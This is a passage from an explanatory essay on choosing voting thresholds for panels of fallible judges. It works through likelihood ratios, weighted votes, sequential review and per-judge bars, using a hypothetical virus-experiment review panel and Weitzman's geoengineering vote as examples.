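Some critics also complain that people invoke the curse to justify censorship. The model doesn't favour censors, because it applies equally to people who can block an action alone. Seven reviewers with the panel's error rates would stop most worthwhile articles if any one of them could suppress an article. A vote would reduce that problem, but the right threshold would still depend on κ, which is high for an article that explains how to make a virus spread through the air and much lower for one that criticises a government.

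Much of the wider dispute is also about κ. The critics tend to think of scientific theories and leaks, where suppression can do great harm and publishing often does limited harm. Bostrom and colleagues are also concerned with engineered viruses and geoengineering, where one mistake could affect everyone. So both sides can accept the same mathematics and still choose different thresholds.

### Weitzman's vote on geoengineering

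In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) derives a voting threshold directly from the unequal costs of the two errors. Cooling the planet with reflective particles might cost only about $8 billion a year, so the country that wants the most cooling could set the level for everyone. Weitzman calls this the free-driver problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem of cutting emissions, where each country leaves the expense to others.

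In Weitzman's model, each citizen has a preferred level of geoengineering. Each unit above that level costs the citizen λ, and each unit below it costs 1 − λ. Now raise the level slightly, and let F be the share of citizens who already have as much as they want. Each of them loses λ per unit, while each of the others gains 1 − λ. The increase reduces the total loss if

(1 − F)(1 − λ) > Fλ

which simplifies to 1 − F > λ. The level should therefore rise only while the share of citizens who want more is greater than λ.

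Weitzman proposes λ = 3/4, which treats too much geoengineering as three times as harmful as too little. A three-quarters majority could then raise the level, and a quarter of the votes could lower it. If 100 citizens each preferred a different level from 1 to 100, the vote would settle at about 25. Ordinary majority voting would settle at about 50, and a free driver would choose 100.

The votes would be held in an international assembly, with each country's weight perhaps based on its population. Weitzman says the three-to-one ratio is somewhat arbitrary and the proposal almost surely naïve. He has no good answer to why countries would agree to be bound. The result also requires that everyone have the same λ and that losses grow in proportion to the distance from the preferred level.

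Weitzman's voters have different interests. A country threatened by heat wants more cooling than one that fears changes in its rainfall, and neither is mistaken. The seven judges disagree only because their evidence is noisy, so the same cost ratio can lead to a different threshold. Suppose a false go-ahead is three times as bad as a missed benefit and the action is as likely to be harmful as safe, so that κ = 3. A three-quarters rule would require approval from six of the seven judges and give a loss of 0.42. A simple majority gives a loss of 0.13, because four approvals from these judges are good evidence that an action is safe.

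### When harm comes in different sizes

Weitzman's model allows any amount of geoengineering, whereas κ and the two approval rates assume that every action is either good or bad. Real harms range from trivial to catastrophic, and judges may find some sizes easier to detect than others. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, a judge's error has the same typical size whatever the initiative's true value, V*, so large harms are much easier to spot than small ones:

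| True value, V* | One judge approves | A majority of seven approves | At least one of seven approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 13.7% | 92.4% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 1.5% | 70.2% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.0009% | 14.9% |

A single approval rate for all harmful initiatives hides these differences. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in the earlier comparison of strategies. Each judge then approves 25% of harmful initiatives on average. With p_B fixed at 0.25, the two-state model predicts that a majority of seven will let through 7.1% of them. The true figure is 13.7%, because mildly harmful initiatives often pass. Yet the model overestimates the average harm per harmful initiative by more than half, predicting 0.056 instead of 0.036 in units of the judges' typical error, because the worst initiatives almost never pass.

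If errors grow with the stakes, approval rates measured on ordinary accidents could instead make judges look better at stopping catastrophes than they are. An experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people may look much like a safe one. If experts misjudge that chance by a factor of ten, they will estimate 100 or 10,000 expected deaths rather than 1,000.

The two-state model is safe to use when outcomes fall into two distinct groups and the approval rates come from cases like those at stake. For the virus experiment, "bad" would have to mean an experiment that causes an outbreak, and p_B = 0.2 the chance that an expert approves one. If harms vary widely, a panel can divide them into classes, each with its own κ and its own chance F of getting through:

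loss = κ₁F₁ + κ₂F₂ + M

Suppose a minor accident has odds of 1 to 10 and is as bad as losing the benefit, so κ₁ = 0.1. Suppose an outbreak has odds of 1 to 1,000 and is 10,000 times as bad, so κ₂ = 10. Letting every outbreak through would then add 100 times as much to the loss as letting every minor accident through. Experts' records on minor accidents would help little in setting k unless the experts were about as good at recognising experiments that could cause an outbreak.

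## Calculating the best threshold

Once a panel has estimated κ and its judges' approval rates, it can calculate the best threshold exactly. For each possible number of approvals, it compares the loss from going ahead with the loss from stopping and picks the option with the smaller loss.

### The rule and its proof

Suppose that s of the N judges approve. The judges are independent given the truth, and all have the same approval rates, p_G and p_B. The loss κF + M is a sum over vote counts, so the panel can settle each count separately. If it goes ahead on s approvals, it lets through every bad action that draws exactly s approvals, which adds κ × P(s | bad) to the loss. If it stops, it gives up every good action that draws s approvals, which adds P(s | good). Going ahead is therefore at least as good as stopping when

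P(s | good) ÷ P(s | bad) ≥ κ

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio of the vote count. Because the votes are independent, it has one factor for each judge:

likelihood ratio = (p_G ÷ p_B)^s × ((1 − p_G) ÷ (1 − p_B))^(N − s)

Since p_G is larger than p_B, each approval raises the ratio and each refusal lowers it. If s approvals are enough, then s + 1 are too, which is why the best rule is a threshold. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives the formula. The best k is the smallest whole number at or above

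[ln κ + N ln((1 − p_B)/(1 − p_G))] ÷ ln[p_G(1 − p_B)/(p_B(1 − p_G))]

If this expression is zero or negative, the group should go ahead without asking anyone. If it is larger than N, the group should refuse even if every judge approves. If it is a whole number below N, that number and the next one up are equally good thresholds.

The threshold rule results from choosing the option with the lower expected loss at every vote count, not from assuming that the group would use a threshold. Therefore, no other way of combining these judges' votes can have a lower expected loss.

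### Six out of seven

For the virus experiment, each approval multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 and each refusal divides it by 4. With s approvals and 7 − s refusals, the ratio is 4^(2s − 7). The formula gives (4.61 + 9.70) ÷ 2.77 = 5.16, so the laboratory should require six approvals.

| k | Likelihood ratio of exactly k approvals | Odds of harm after exactly k approvals | Values of κ for which k is best | Loss at κ = 100 |
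|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,024 | 102 to 1 | 1/16,384 to 1/1,024 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 6.4 to 1 | 1/1,024 to 1/64 | 42.3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 to 2.5 | 1/64 to 1/4 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 to 40 | 1/4 to 4 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 64 | 1 to 640 | 4 to 64 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 1 to 10,240 | 64 to 1,024 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 1 to 163,840 | 1,024 to 16,384 | 0.79 |
| Never proceed | | | above 16,384 | 1 |

The odds of harm start at 1 to 10, and five approvals against two refusals reduce them to 1 to 640. An outbreak is 1,000 times as bad as losing the vaccine, so the expected harm is still about one and a half times the expected benefit. With six approvals and one refusal, the expected harm falls to about a tenth of the expected benefit.

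Requiring six approvals lets through about one bad experiment in 2,700 and blocks 42% of good ones. Requiring all seven would let through fewer bad experiments, which at κ = 100 would reduce the loss by 0.04, but it would also block another 37% of good experiments, which would add 0.37.

The one-actor rule is best only when κ lies between 1/16,384 and 1/1,024. If the prior odds of harm are 1 to 10, this means losing the benefit must be at least 100 times as bad as the harm. The veto rule is best when κ lies between 1,024 and 16,384. At the same prior odds, this means the harm must be between about 10,000 and 164,000 times as bad as losing the benefit.

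Above that range, the judges' votes cannot justify going ahead. Even seven approvals leave odds of harm of 1 to 163,840, which is too high if an outbreak is a million times as bad as losing the vaccine. The laboratory should refuse without holding a vote, or find better evidence. This case is easy to mistake for one that calls for unanimity. At κ = 100,000, the veto rule has a loss of 2.07, about twice the loss from refusing every experiment.

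Some institutions split their reviewers into separate boards and require each board to agree. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) suggests that a suitable split should do at least as well as a single committee. With equally accurate, independent judges, a split cannot do better, because only the number of approvals matters. Suppose the laboratory divides its seven experts into boards of three and four, and requires approval from all of the first board and three members of the second. An experiment still needs at least six approvals, but a single refusal from the smaller board now blocks it. The loss rises from 0.46 to 0.60.

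### When κ is only a rough estimate

In this example, κ must increase sixteenfold to raise the best threshold by one approval, so a rough estimate of κ is often enough. With prior odds of 1 to 10, six approvals are best whether an outbreak is 700 or 10,000 times as bad as losing the vaccine.

A graph can show the best threshold over a wider range of κ. For a given threshold, the loss κF + M is a straight line in κ, with slope F and height M at κ = 0. Stricter rules have lines that start higher and rise more slowly. The lines for k and k + 1 cross where κ equals the likelihood ratio of exactly k approvals, and the best rule at any κ is the one whose line is lowest. Li and Hai use these crossings when κ is uncertain, and prove that the best threshold never falls as κ rises, even when judges differ in accuracy.

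Suppose the panel thinks κ could be 20 or 500, values that lie on either side of the crossing at 64:

| | Loss if κ = 20 | Loss if κ = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Five approvals | 0.24 | 2.48 |
| Six approvals | 0.43 | 0.61 |

If the two values are equally likely, the average is 260 and six approvals are best. A panel unwilling to give probabilities can compare the mistakes instead. Requiring six approvals when five would have been right adds 0.19 to the loss, while the opposite mistake adds 1.88. In general, the loss from a threshold that is too high is limited, because at worst it blocks every good action, but the loss from one that is too low keeps growing with κ. A panel that is unsure about a possible catastrophe therefore has a reason to lean towards the higher threshold, as long as it still expects to do better than it would by refusing every action.

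### Where the formula comes from

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush solved an early version of the problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). They looked for the best way to combine the opinions of people who share the same aims but differ in ability, considering only rules that treat the two options alike. Their 1984 paper, *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, added unequal priors and unequal costs. When the experts are equally skilled, its theorem reduces to a k-of-N rule, with simple majority and ignoring all the experts as special cases. Their companion paper, *Are qualified majority rules special?*, uses the same reasoning to justify supermajorities. The required majority depends on the members' ability, their number and any initial bias towards the status quo.

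Sah and Stiglitz, working on the economics of organisations, identified the best threshold by comparing each one with its neighbours, but they did not solve for k directly. Sah (1990) did so in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, a paper for reliability engineers. The system's components are relays that sometimes fail to close and sometimes fail to open, and the system closes if at least k of them do. Sah points out that a committee of fallible members works in the same way. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, then unified several of these earlier results in a more general theorem.

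The results of the economic papers should be applied with care when the stakes are catastrophic. Nitzan and Paroush allow for ignoring the experts, but Sah and Stiglitz assume that some threshold is profitable, and Sah considers only thresholds from 0 to N. If the threshold can't exceed N, the answer for a very large κ is unanimity, even though the right decision is to refuse however the judges vote. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) avoids the problem by allowing a threshold of N + 1, which no vote can reach.

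Labels can also cause mistakes because they differ between papers. Sah and Stiglitz call rejecting a good project a type I error, while Li and Hai use the same name for accepting a bad one. Sah uses β for the quantity called κ here, but Koh (2004), in *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations*, uses β for its reciprocal, 1/κ. Combining a formula from one paper with costs from another could turn a κ of 100 into 0.01. The best threshold for the seven judges would then appear to be two instead of six.

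### Judges of unequal skill

Real experts differ in skill, and a count of approvals ignores who gave them. Nitzan and Paroush show how much each vote should weigh. If judge i is right with probability p_i whether the action is good or bad, the weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right:

w_i = ln(p_i ÷ (1 − p_i))

The group should go ahead if the approving judges' total weight exceeds the refusing judges' by at least ln κ. As in the earlier proof, each judge contributes a factor to the likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that statisticians know this rule as naive Bayes, a standard method for combining independent clues. The rule also follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about likelihood ratios in statistical testing.

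A judge who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The weight is 1.39 at 80%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. A judge who is right half the time has a weight of zero, since their vote carries no information.

Suppose a specialist who is right 95% of the time replaces one of the seven judges on the virus panel. At κ = 100, the experiment should go ahead if the specialist and at least four of the other six approve, because the likelihood ratio is then at least 19 × 4² = 304. It should also go ahead if the specialist refuses and all six others approve, since 4⁶ ÷ 19 is about 216. Exactly five approvals are therefore enough only if one is the specialist's, a condition no k-of-N rule can reproduce. The best rule with equal votes requires five approvals and has a loss of 0.35, which weighted votes reduce to 0.22.

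If one judge is accurate enough, the others' votes cannot change the result. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the smallest example, in which two judges of unequal accuracy disagree and nothing else favours either answer. The weighted rule always follows the better judge, so the pair is right as often as that judge alone. With κ = 1, a judge who is right 95% of the time should also overrule two who are each right 80% of the time, because odds of 19 to 1 outweigh 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. Three 80% judges who agree would outweigh the 95% judge by 64 to 19.

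Many judges are better at recognising good actions than bad ones, or the reverse. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give each such judge's approval a weight of ln[p_G(1 − p_B)/(p_B(1 − p_G))], and the group goes ahead if the total weight of the approvals reaches a fixed quota. When all judges have the same p_G and p_B, dividing the quota by this weight gives the formula for k.

Weights also have practical drawbacks. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich point out that votes may have to count equally if ballots must stay secret, for example when a proposal is unpopular. Setting the weights also requires knowing how skilled each judge is. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* finds that when the judges' skills must be estimated from past records, there is no single best rule unless the group starts with a prior for how skilled they are likely to be. Without a prior, a few lucky calls could give one expert far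 too much influence.

### How the number of judges changes the answer

When judges are equally accurate about good and bad actions, the formula simplifies. Write p for the chance that a judge is right. The best k is then the smallest whole number at or above

N/2 + ln κ ÷ (2 ln(p/(1 − p)))

The second term does not depend on N. The prior and the costs add a fixed number of votes to half the panel, however large the panel is. At κ = 100 and 80% accuracy the addition is 1.66 votes, which matters a great deal among seven judges and very little among 101:

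| Judges | Approvals required | Share | Loss at κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | always refuse | | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 83% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 6 | 86% | 0.46 |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 21 | 13 | 62% | 0.02 |
| 101 | 53 | 52% | almost 0 |

The likelihood ratio depends on the lead, meaning approvals minus refusals. A vote of 53 to 48 has the same ratio as a vote of 6 to 1, because each refusal cancels an approval. But if the judges really are independent and right 80% of the time, a vote as close as 53 to 48 is extremely unlikely whether the action is good or bad. If a real panel split this way, that would be strong evidence that the assumptions were false, perhaps because the judges shared an error. The figures for large panels are therefore much less trustworthy than those for small ones.

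Sah and Stiglitz treated k and N as continuous and showed that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number required should grow more slowly than the committee. If judges make both errors equally often, the threshold should rise by one for every two members added. It should rise faster if judges are less likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

Sah later proved exact versions. Each added judge raises the threshold, before rounding, by more than p_B but less than p_G. As the panel grows, the share of approvals required falls if κ is above 1 and rises if κ is below 1. The share does not always approach one half. Suppose the judges are lenient, and each approves 90% of good actions and 40% of bad ones. A refusal then divides the likelihood ratio by 6, while an approval multiplies it by only 2.25, so it takes more than two approvals to offset one refusal.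 The best share approaches 69% as the panel grows. At κ = 100, a panel of seven such judges would have to be unanimous, and a panel of 101 would need 72 approvals.

Cautious judges who approve 60% of good actions and 10% of bad ones have the same sensitivity as the lenient ones, a d′ of about 1.53. With seven cautious judges, four approvals are enough at κ = 100. The right threshold therefore depends on how cautious each judge already is, and a group needs to recalculate k if its judges become stricter or more lenient.

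An extra judge does not always help. Sah shows that if two thresholds are equally good for a panel, removing one judge does no harm as long as the smaller panel uses its own best threshold. At κ = 64, for example, a panel of seven does equally well requiring five or six approvals, and a panel of six does just as well. At κ = 100, the seventh judge reduces the loss by only 0.04, while the eighth reduces it by 0.13. The difference arises because approvals must lead by at least 3.3 votes. An even-sized panel can meet this with a lead of four, but an odd-sized panel can only have odd leads, so it needs five.

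### How accuracy changes the answer

With seven judges and κ = 100, the best threshold falls as the judges improve:

| Chance that each judge is right | Best rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | always refuse | 1 |
| 70% | 7 of 7 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 6 of 7 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 5 of 7 | 0.04 |

When judges are more accurate, each approval is stronger evidence, so fewer approvals are needed to outweigh the same κ. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, for judges who make both errors equally often, the best rule moves closer to a majority as accuracy improves, from above when κ is more than 1 and from below when it is less.

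Requiring unanimity from a small panel does not make up for weak judges. At 60% accuracy, each approval multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.5, so 12 judges must all approve for the ratio to reach 100. But 12 such judges would all approve a good experiment only about once in 460 cases, so the panel would refuse nearly everything and its loss would be 0.9995. A panel of 101 such judges needs 57 approvals and has a loss of about 0.26, which is between the losses for panels of nine and ten judges with 80% accuracy. A laboratory that can either train its reviewers or recruit more of them can therefore gain a great deal from training.

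### When each judgment has a cost

In the model so far, adding judges never makes the decision worse, and a large enough panel almost never errs. Sah and Stiglitz argue that real organisations remain fallible because evaluation is costly. In the virus experiment, an eighth judge is worth paying for if the review costs less than about 12% of the vaccine's value, while for the seventh the limit was only about 4%. Sah and Stiglitz find that when each member costs more, the best committee has fewer members and a lower threshold, but the threshold falls by less than the number of members.

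A group can save money without changing any decision by consulting its judges one at a time. Under a six-of-seven rule, it can stop at the second refusal or the sixth approval. A bad experiment would need 2.5 reviews on average and a good one 5.8. With prior odds of harm of 1 to 10, the overall average is 5.5 reviews instead of seven.

The savings are larger still under the extreme rules. If all seven judges must approve, the first refusal ends the process, so a bad experiment needs 1.25 reviews on average. If one approval is enough, a good experiment needs the same number. Sah and Stiglitz therefore find that as evaluations become more expensive, both extreme rules improve relative to a committee that votes all at once. But reviewing in sequence takes time. If delay reduces the value of accepted projects, the committee loses the least value and a chain in which every judge must approve loses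 the most.

When each review costs money, it may be worth ending the reviews before the outcome is certain. *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Koh, 2005) shows that the best procedure uses two limits after each review. The group goes ahead with the action if the approvals so far are above the upper limit, rejects it if they are below the lower one, and otherwise asks another judge. The limits are closer together when reviews are more expensive.

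Suppose that each review of the virus experiment costs 5% of the vaccine's value. Working backwards from the seventh judge gives the best procedure at κ = 100:

- If the first five judges all approve, go ahead without asking the other two.
- If one judge refuses, continue until there are six approvals.
- If a second judge refuses, stop.

Five approvals with no refusals have a likelihood ratio of 1,024, the same as six approvals with one refusal. The chance that the two judges not yet asked would both refuse is too small to justify the cost of asking them. If each review cost more than about a tenth of the vaccine's value, the laboratory would do better to reject the action before asking any judges.

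The same reasoning applies when votes arrive over time and delay is harmful. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) compares the harm from delay with the chance that later votes will reverse the result. It is best to stop if the expected gain from a reversal is less than the harm from waiting one more period, and to continue if that gain exceeds the harm from waiting until the deadline. As evidence accumulates, the chance of a reversal falls exponentially while the harm from waiting grows only steadily, so a clear early lead can justify closing the vote.

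### When the extreme rules are best

Koh also works out when a fixed panel should use one of the extreme rules. If κ is above 1, the smallest panel worth consulting has ln κ ÷ ln(p_G/p_B) judges, rounded up, and all of them must approve. The virus experiment needs four judges, because three approvals have a likelihood ratio of only 64, which is too low to justify going ahead. If κ is below 1, the smallest useful panel follows the one-actor rule. In Koh's analysis, these rules are best only at the minimum size, and larger panels should use thresholds between the extremes. Because of rounding, an extreme rule sometimes remains best for a slightly larger panel. At κ = 100, five judges with 80% accuracy must still be unanimous, but six need only five approvals.

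Groups that insist on unanimity for other reasons should therefore keep the panel small. Sah and Stiglitz give a formula for the best length of a chain in which every level must approve. If reviews are free, the formula gives 4.75 for the virus experiment. The best whole number is five judges, with a loss of 0.70. Adding a sixth judge as a precaution would raise the loss to 0.74, and a seventh would raise it to 0.79, because each new judge blocks more good experiments while the risk of a false go-ahead is already small.

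Koh's 2004 paper goes much further, concluding that only the extreme rules can be best if a group can choose its size, its threshold and its judges' personal bars together, and each extra judge adds a cost: unanimity when κ is above 1, and a single approval when it is below 1. The argument depends on the claim that, with the right personal bar, panels of different sizes do equally well before costs, so the smallest panel is the cheapest.

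That claim fails for independent judges like those on the virus panel. With 21 judges and 13 approvals required, the loss is 0.02. If all 21 had to approve, the loss would be about 0.31 even if each judge used the best personal bar for that rule, assuming that the judges' scores follow bell curves. When reviews are cheap, a large panel with an intermediate threshold is clearly better. Unanimity is reasonable when κ is above 1 and reviews are so expensive that the group can afford only a few, but Koh's result doesn't justify it as a general rule.

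## Setting each judge's own bar together with the group's threshold

The formula for the best k treats the judges' approval rates as fixed, but those rates depend on each judge's bar, which the judge can change. An expert who knows that an experiment might start an outbreak will probably want stronger evidence than one who thinks the worst outcome is a ruined sample. If the experts' bars already allow for the harm an outbreak would do, and the laboratory then raises k for the same reason, the panel counts that harm twice.

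### Judges who each allow for the full cost

On the panel's bell curves, scores average 0 for bad experiments and 1.683 for good ones, and approval rates of 0.8 and 0.2 put the bar at 0.84. An expert deciding alone should approve only if the score is at least κ times as probable for a good experiment as for a bad one. That puts the bar at

ln κ ÷ d′ + d′/2

At κ = 100 this is 3.58. The expert then approves about 2.9% of good experiments and 0.02% of bad ones.

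If all seven experts reason this way, a single approval is strong evidence. One approval and six refusals have a likelihood ratio of about 140, which is above κ, so the best rule for these judges is k = 1. A majority rule would let through only about one in 43,000 good experiments.

Marshall and colleagues find the same pattern in large groups. They let each member choose the bar that would be best for a lone decision-maker, and then look for a quorum between the resulting approval rates, p_B and p_G. They simulate three cases with a sensitivity of 1. In the terms used here, with the approval rates worked out from their parameters, the cases are:

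| Prior chance that the action is good | Cost of a false go-ahead ÷ cost of a missed benefit | κ | p_G | p_B | Quorum that works in a large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 4.3 | 0.17 | 0.025 | 3.5% |

Majority voting fails in all three cases. A large group approves almost everything in the first two and almost nothing in the third. In the second case, the group is right 70% of the time, while a single member is right 75% of the time. If the judges have a sensitivity of 1, a simple majority suits a large group only when κ is between about 0.6 and 1.6.

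Marshall and colleagues conclude that a group should typically use a quorum below one half when false positives are harmful or good actions are rare. This is consistent with the earlier result that a higher κ calls for a higher k, because that result holds the judges' bars fixed as κ rises. In their model, the bars rise with κ, so each approval becomes rarer and more convincing, and the group needs fewer of them. Putting the approval rates from their model into the formula for k also gives a low threshold.

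The formula is still necessary because a quorum anywhere between p_B and p_G is sure to work only in a very large group. In the third case, a group of 100 with a 3.5% quorum needs four approvals. A bad action would get that many about 25% of the time, and the loss would be 1.06, slightly worse than refusing everything. The formula gives a threshold of nine approvals, which reduces the loss to about 0.01.

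For the panel of seven, the best k depends on who has already allowed for κ:

| κ | Bars stay at 0.84 | Each judge applies κ alone | Bar and k chosen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k = 4, loss 0.07 | bar 0.84, k = 4, loss 0.07 | bar 0.84, k = 4, loss 0.07 |
| 10 | k = 5, loss 0.19 | bar 2.21, k = 2, loss 0.37 | bar 1.13, k = 4, loss 0.18 |
| 100 | k = 6, loss 0.46 | bar 3.58, k = 1, loss 0.93 | bar 1.07, k = 5, loss 0.38 |

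Leaving all the caution to the individual judges is the worst arrangement when κ is high. At κ = 100 it does little better than refusing every experiment, even though each judge's bar is right for someone deciding alone.

### Choosing the bar and the threshold together

To find the best common bar for a given k, imagine raising everyone's bar very slightly. A judge whose score was just above the old bar now refuses. This changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the other judges approve, which has a probability proportional to p_B^(k−1) × (1 − p_B)^(N−k) for a bad action and p_G^(k−1) × (1 − p_G)^(N−k) for a good one. At the best bar, the harm avoided equals the benefit lost, so

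(likelihood ratio of a score at the bar) × (p_G ÷ p_B)^(k−1) × ((1 − p_G) ÷ (1 − p_B))^(N−k) = κ

*Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (Rhim and Goyal, 2014) gives an equivalent condition. If one judge's score is exactly at the bar, and k − 1 of the others approve while N − k refuse, the combined evidence should be just enough to go ahead.

The approval rates depend on the bar, so a computer has to solve the equation by trial and error. Zhang, Varshney and Wesel (2002), in *Optimal bi-level quantization of i.i.d. sensor observations for binary hypothesis testing*, show that this search is easy, because for a given k the error has a single valley as the bar moves. Repeating the search for each k gives these results for the virus experiment at κ = 100:

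| k | Best common bar | Evidence a judge needs before approving (odds for a good action) | p_G | p_B | Missed benefit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 | 115 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 13 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.009 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 5.3 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
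| 6 | 0.72 | 1 to 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 1 to 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The odds in the third column cover only the judge's own evidence, not the prior. Under the best rule, five approvals out of seven, a judge should approve once that evidence favours safety by about 1.5 to 1. Four other approvals multiply these odds by about 690 and two refusals multiply them by about 0.099, which brings the combined odds to 100 to 1. Under the veto rule, judges should approve even when their own evidence points moderately towards harm, because six other approvals would outweigh it.

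Judges may find such a low bar uncomfortable. With the bar at 1.07, each judge approves 14% of bad experiments, and a laboratory that relied on only one such judge would have a loss of about 14.5. Tsitsiklis warns in *Decentralized Detection* that it is generally wrong to treat the messages in a system like this as tentative decisions, because the messages that help the group most can be very poor decisions on their own.

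When each judge's bar is set to suit the voting rule, the exact value of k matters much less. Any threshold from four to six then has a loss within about 0.05 of the best, whereas with the bar fixed at 0.84, a majority rule has a loss of 3.37 and a six-vote rule has a loss of 0.46. But if judges use the best bar for a six-vote rule and the laboratory then switches to a simple majority, the loss rises from 0.43 to about 5.8. A panel that changes its threshold should therefore tell its judges the new threshold and how much evidence to require under it.

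### Whether every judge needs the same bar

Engineers studied this problem for networks of sensors. For example, each radar station might send a single yes or no to a centre, which decides whether an aircraft is present. In *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, Tenney and Sandell (1981) treated the sensors as a team with a shared goal. According to Tsitsiklis, they proved that each of two sensors should compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold, and later work extended this to larger networks. The result requires the sensors' errors to be independent given the truth.

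The best thresholds can differ even between identical sensors. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives a small example that also works for reviewers. Two equally skilled reviewers each see a result that is clean, unclear or alarming. A good proposal looks clean 80% of the time, unclear 20% of the time and never alarming. A bad proposal is equally likely to produce each result. Good and bad proposals are equally common, and both errors are equally bad.

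The best arrangement requires both reviewers to approve, with one approving only clean results and the other approving clean or unclear ones. The pair is then wrong 21.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% if both approve unclear results and 23.6% if neither does. Different bars work better here because, with only three possible results, a shared bar must be too strict or too lenient, and two different bars allow a compromise.

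The gain is small here, and there is good evidence that it usually is. Tsitsiklis proves that a common bar loses almost nothing with two hypotheses and very many sensors, because the error probability still falls exponentially at the best possible rate. Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection*, prove that a common bar loses nothing for two sensors with bell-curve noise. Rhim and Goyal found the same in numerical experiments with up to seven sensors and fixed k-of-N rules, a setting that includes the virus panel.

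A common bar also justifies the k-of-N rule. If the bars differ, an approval from a strict judge is stronger evidence for going ahead than one from an equally skilled but lenient judge, and the best rule may have to give the two approvals different weights.

Without a common bar, searching for the best combination of bars and voting rule quickly becomes impractical as judges are added. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) describes solving for the best bars under every sensible way of combining the votes, then comparing the results. There are 168 such ways for four sensors and 7,581 for five. With a common bar and a k-of-N rule, seven judges require only seven searches, one for each value of k.

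Rhim and Goyal show that equally accurate judges who vote in turn should not adjust their bars after seeing earlier votes. Suppose the first of the seven experts approves the virus experiment under the five-vote rule. The approval is evidence that harm is less likely and reduces κ from 100 to about 20, so the next expert has a reason to be more lenient. But only four more approvals are now needed from six experts, which is a reason to be stricter. The two effects cancel exactly, so the best bar is still 1.07. The proof assumes that the first voter's bar is the same whether or not others will see the vote. Rhim and Goyal confirmed this assumption numerically for up to nine judges.

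When judges differ in accuracy, seeing earlier votes can help, except under the one-actor and veto rules. In Rhim and Goyal's examples with three judges and a majority rule, the group did best when the judge of middling accuracy voted first.

### Asking for estimates instead of votes

A vote discards most of what a judge knows. An expert whose score is barely above the bar and one who is almost certain both say yes. If the seven experts reported their scores, the laboratory could multiply their likelihood ratios and go ahead if the product reached κ. With the bell curves used here, this means going ahead if the average score is at least

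ln κ ÷ (N × d′) + d′/2

or 1.23 for the virus experiment. The loss falls to 0.17, less than half the 0.38 from the best vote. Without the scores, the laboratory would need eleven experts to do as well, even with the best bar and threshold.

Votes and scores can favour opposite decisions. Suppose five experts have scores of 1.1 and two have scores of −1.5. The experiment goes ahead under the five-vote rule, but the combined evidence favours harm by about 300 to 1, because the five approving scores are only just above the bar while the other two are far below it.

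The advantage of pooling depends on how much is lost when the judges make a mistake. In the comparison of strategies for five agents by Bostrom and colleagues, acting on the average estimate did barely better than a majority vote. The loss from a mistake there is proportional to the initiative's true value, and the two methods mostly disagree about initiatives whose value is close to zero, so little is lost when they do. Mistakes matter more in the virus experiment, where every false go-ahead is a catastrophe.

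When a panel asks for numbers, each expert should report how strongly their own evidence favours one answer over the other, and the panel should add the prior once. If experts instead report an overall probability of harm, each report already includes the prior. Multiplying the odds from seven such reports would count prior odds of 10 to 1 in favour of safety seven times instead of once, which would overstate the odds of safety by a factor of a million.

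The experts must also use the scale in the same way and report honestly. If six experts had an average score of 0, which is typical of a bad experiment, the seventh could still push the average over the limit by reporting 8.7. Under a vote, the same exaggeration would count as only one approval. Using the middle score instead of the average would prevent this, but comparing the middle of seven scores with a bar is the same as taking a majority vote at that bar, so the loss could not fall below 0.39. A panel could instead cap extreme scores, which would limit any one expert's influence and keep some of the extra information.

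Pooling may also take too much time. Rhim and Goyal give the example of three physicians choosing between medication and surgery. They would decide best by sharing every test result, but that is slow and requires someone who can interpret all the results together. If each physician knows how strict to be, they can vote instead, which takes less time and effort.

### When no vote can be held

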